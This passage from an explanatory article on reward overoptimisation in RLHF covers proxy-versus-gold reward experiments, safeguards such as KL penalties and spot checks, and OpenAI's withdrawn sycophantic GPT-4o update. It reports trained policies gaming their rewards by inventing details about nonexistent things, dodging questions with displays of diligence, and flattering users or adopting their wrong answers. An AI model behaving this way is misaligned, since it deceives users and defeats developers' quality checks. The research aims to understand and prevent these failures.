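The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's summaries, so a developer could not use it to find the peak.

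### What later experiments found

The gold score does not always fall in later experiments. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with β = 0.005, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. The gold score levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

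The researchers credit the KL penalty for the plateau. In an exploratory run with β = 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. This is weak evidence, because they ran each of the two stronger penalties only once. It does fit the comparison with early stopping, since a policy that stops changing near the peak will have a flat gold score.

The plateau also hid serious failures. Wang and colleagues asked the policies ordinary factual questions, along with about 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist:

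| Policy | Correct answers to factual questions | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on a Qwen-based reward | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on a Llama-based reward | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on a Qwen-based reward | 30% | 10% | 100% |
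| Llama, trained on a Llama-based reward | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could distinguish true answers from false ones. The Qwen-based model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the policies trained on it invented more. The Llama-based model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and the policies trained on it mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. This is a clear 2026 example of a training reward producing unwanted behaviour, though in an experiment with small models, not a released product.

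*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes long-windedness, flattery and fabrication as complementary strategies that together make the proxy diverge from true quality. The experiment suggests that the mix of strategies depends on the reward model. The policies tended to adopt wrong answers that users suggested. Neither reward model penalised this habit or scored it higher than disagreement, so it persisted but did not grow.

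The older pattern of a rise then a fall has also appeared with a newer kind of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. A stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, provided the gold score on questions outside the training data. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

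A flawed reward doesn't always produce the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work that also identifies cases of steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the reward's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that if a reward correctly ranks just the best 10% of responses, the policy can come close to the best achievable results at moderate KL divergence, even if the reward misjudges the rest. Errors among the highest-scoring responses may do little harm at first but cause a collapse as KL divergence grows.

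### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons behind its reward. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation sd. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

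gain in true reward ≤ sd × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the chance that any given response is relevant to the prompt.

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so the policy cannot expect to do better than the best of those 2pM. If p is 1%, 3,000 comparisons can support about 4.1 nats of useful movement and 300,000 can support about 8.7. The hundredfold increase in data raises the largest possible gain by only 45%. (These figures are original calculations.)

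The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so this test can hardly distinguish the two. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy, and used no human labels. Real reward models generalise to responses that nobody compared, which the theory does not account for.

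### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on labelled pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead them to pick the wrong one. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it.

Suppose the policy gives A and B half the time each, and A is better. The force that a training step exerts on the odds of A is a quarter of the gap between their scores, so it is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.025 for a gap of 0.1. Both rewards are perfectly accurate, but training on the second is ten times slower. With a KL penalty, the result is weaker too. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives A 88% of the time with the larger gap and 55% with the smaller one. (These are original calculations.)

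Rescaling the scores would fix this simple case but may not work in general, because a reward model can give very different scores to responses the policy never gives and nearly equal scores to the likely ones. Razin and colleagues therefore measure reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold.

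They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, again with a reward model standing in for the true reward. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them scores that were close together. It improved the policy more slowly than rewards that correctly ranked only about 60% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. For the first couple of passes through the data, one flawed reward worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy, but these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

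The advantage of a flawed reward is temporary. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner than with an accurate reward and could then fall. Training on accurate rewards also usually reached a given quality with less KL divergence. Accuracy therefore still matters for long training runs. The best reward model differed between starting policies, so developers cannot rely on a public ranking alone to choose one.

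### A gold model is not a population of people

In all these experiments, a response counts as good if the gold model scores it highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out another source of error, the difference between labels and what people intend. Their gold model also gives each response one fixed score, so its labels contain no inconsistency or disagreement.

In the earlier 60/40 population, a gold model fitted to the pooled choices would score A above B, although B has higher average utility. If a proxy copied that gold model perfectly, optimising the proxy would raise both scores together while average utility fell, and the curves would show no overoptimisation. The curves can therefore show how badly a proxy copies its labels, but not whether those labels reflect average utility.

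The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Later researchers have added judges from unrelated model families. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two such judges agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its score curve without making it fall, though they cannot rule out a bias that changes as the policy does.

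### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

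OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal puts a candid answer ahead of a flattering one by 1, and user ratings put the flattering answer ahead by 2. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.4. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, although neither signal has changed. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

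OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company has not published an experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI also does not mention a KL penalty in its account, so the case cannot show whether a stronger one would have helped.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

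The user trial could not serve as an independent check because it measured whether people liked the responses, which was close to what the new reward measured, so flattery would raise both. The shopping chatbot described earlier had the same problem, since customers were satisfied until they learned what they had bought. OpenAI later said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. Its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that one default personality cannot suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

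### How strong the KL penalty is in practice

According to Lambert, cited at the start, most RLHF implementations keep the penalty as of 2026, while many recipes for reasoning models drop it because automatically checked answers leave less to exploit. Tests of published models give this reason some support. Wang and colleagues examined three series of open models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, at successive stages of training. Heavy formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training but stayed flat in the final stage, which rewarded verifiable answers without a reward model. However, formatting is only one habit that a reward could encourage.

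Researchers who keep the KL penalty often make it very weak. The examples in earlier sections used β between 0.05 and 2, but Wang and colleagues used 0.005, which they call standard, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 0.0001. Commercial developers may choose different values from these research settings.

At these values, the earlier guarantee on average utility is almost empty. With σ = 1, the largest possible fall, σ²/(2β), is 100 at β = 0.005 and 5,000 at β = 0.0001. Wang and colleagues compare policies at divergences of up to 64 nats, which at β = 0.005 costs only 0.32 units of reward. Their plateau is therefore evidence about how particular training runs behaved, and the guarantee does not explain it. (The calculations are original.)

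### How well the other safeguards work

If the KL penalty is weak, training has to rely heavily on other safeguards. One of the simplest is to keep the reward within a fixed range, but in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, true quality fell even though the rubric scores already ran from 0 to 1. With that range and β = 0.005, the earlier limit for bounded rewards would let the optimal policy make a response up to e²⁰⁰ times as likely as it was before training, which is too loose a limit to matter in practice.

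Yang and colleagues instead ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy could not rely on satisfying the same ones. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on every criterion fell 21.5 points from its peak. The fall was 18.0 points when 30% of the criteria were ignored and 16.4 when 50% were. Both of these policies finished near 53%, about 7 points above the one trained on every criterion.

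Stopping earlier would have given a better result, since the policy trained on every criterion had reached 67.5% before it declined. Razin and colleagues describe training for only a few passes through the data as common practice. But the peak was not visible in the training score. Yang and colleagues saw it only because they consulted the more expensive judge every 20 steps, and without such a check a developer has to guess when to stop.

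The evidence for combining several reward models is mixed. The hope is that they will make different mistakes, so that a response has to satisfy all of them to score well. But planning for the worst case can be too conservative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports tests in which a standard worst-case method reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary PPO.

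Wang and colleagues tested an ensemble that used the lower of two reward models' scores. They compared it with a penalty on length and with spot checks, in which a random share of responses received the gold reward, usually with a fine if the proxy had greatly overrated them. AI judges then compared each trained policy with the starting one:

| Safeguard | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
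| KL penalty only | 66.6% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower of two rewards | 61.4% |
| Gold reward for 5% of responses, no fine | 68.0% |
| Gold reward for 2% of responses, large fine | 67.2% |
| Gold reward for 20% of responses, small fine | 71.4% |

The ensemble and the length penalty both did worse than no extra safeguard. An ensemble of two small models is a limited test, but it shows that adding reward models does not reliably help. Frequent checks with small fines did better than rare checks with large ones, even though the expected fine was the same. Outside an experiment, a developer has no gold model, so people or a more expensive judge would have to do the checking.

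Collecting fresh labels addresses the cause Gao and colleagues consider most important, because the reward model is then trained on what the policy currently produces. Their formula predicts that splitting a run into k rounds, with new labels for each, adds b × d × log k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would raise the gain by 69% and four by 139% (original calculations). This assumes that every round works as well as the first and that distances can be summed across rounds.

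Wolf and colleagues tested repeated labelling with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains faded after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early mistakes.

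These fresh labels were correct by definition because they came from the gold model, but new labels from people can still contain the old error. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were fresh feedback on ChatGPT's responses, and the company thinks they helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.
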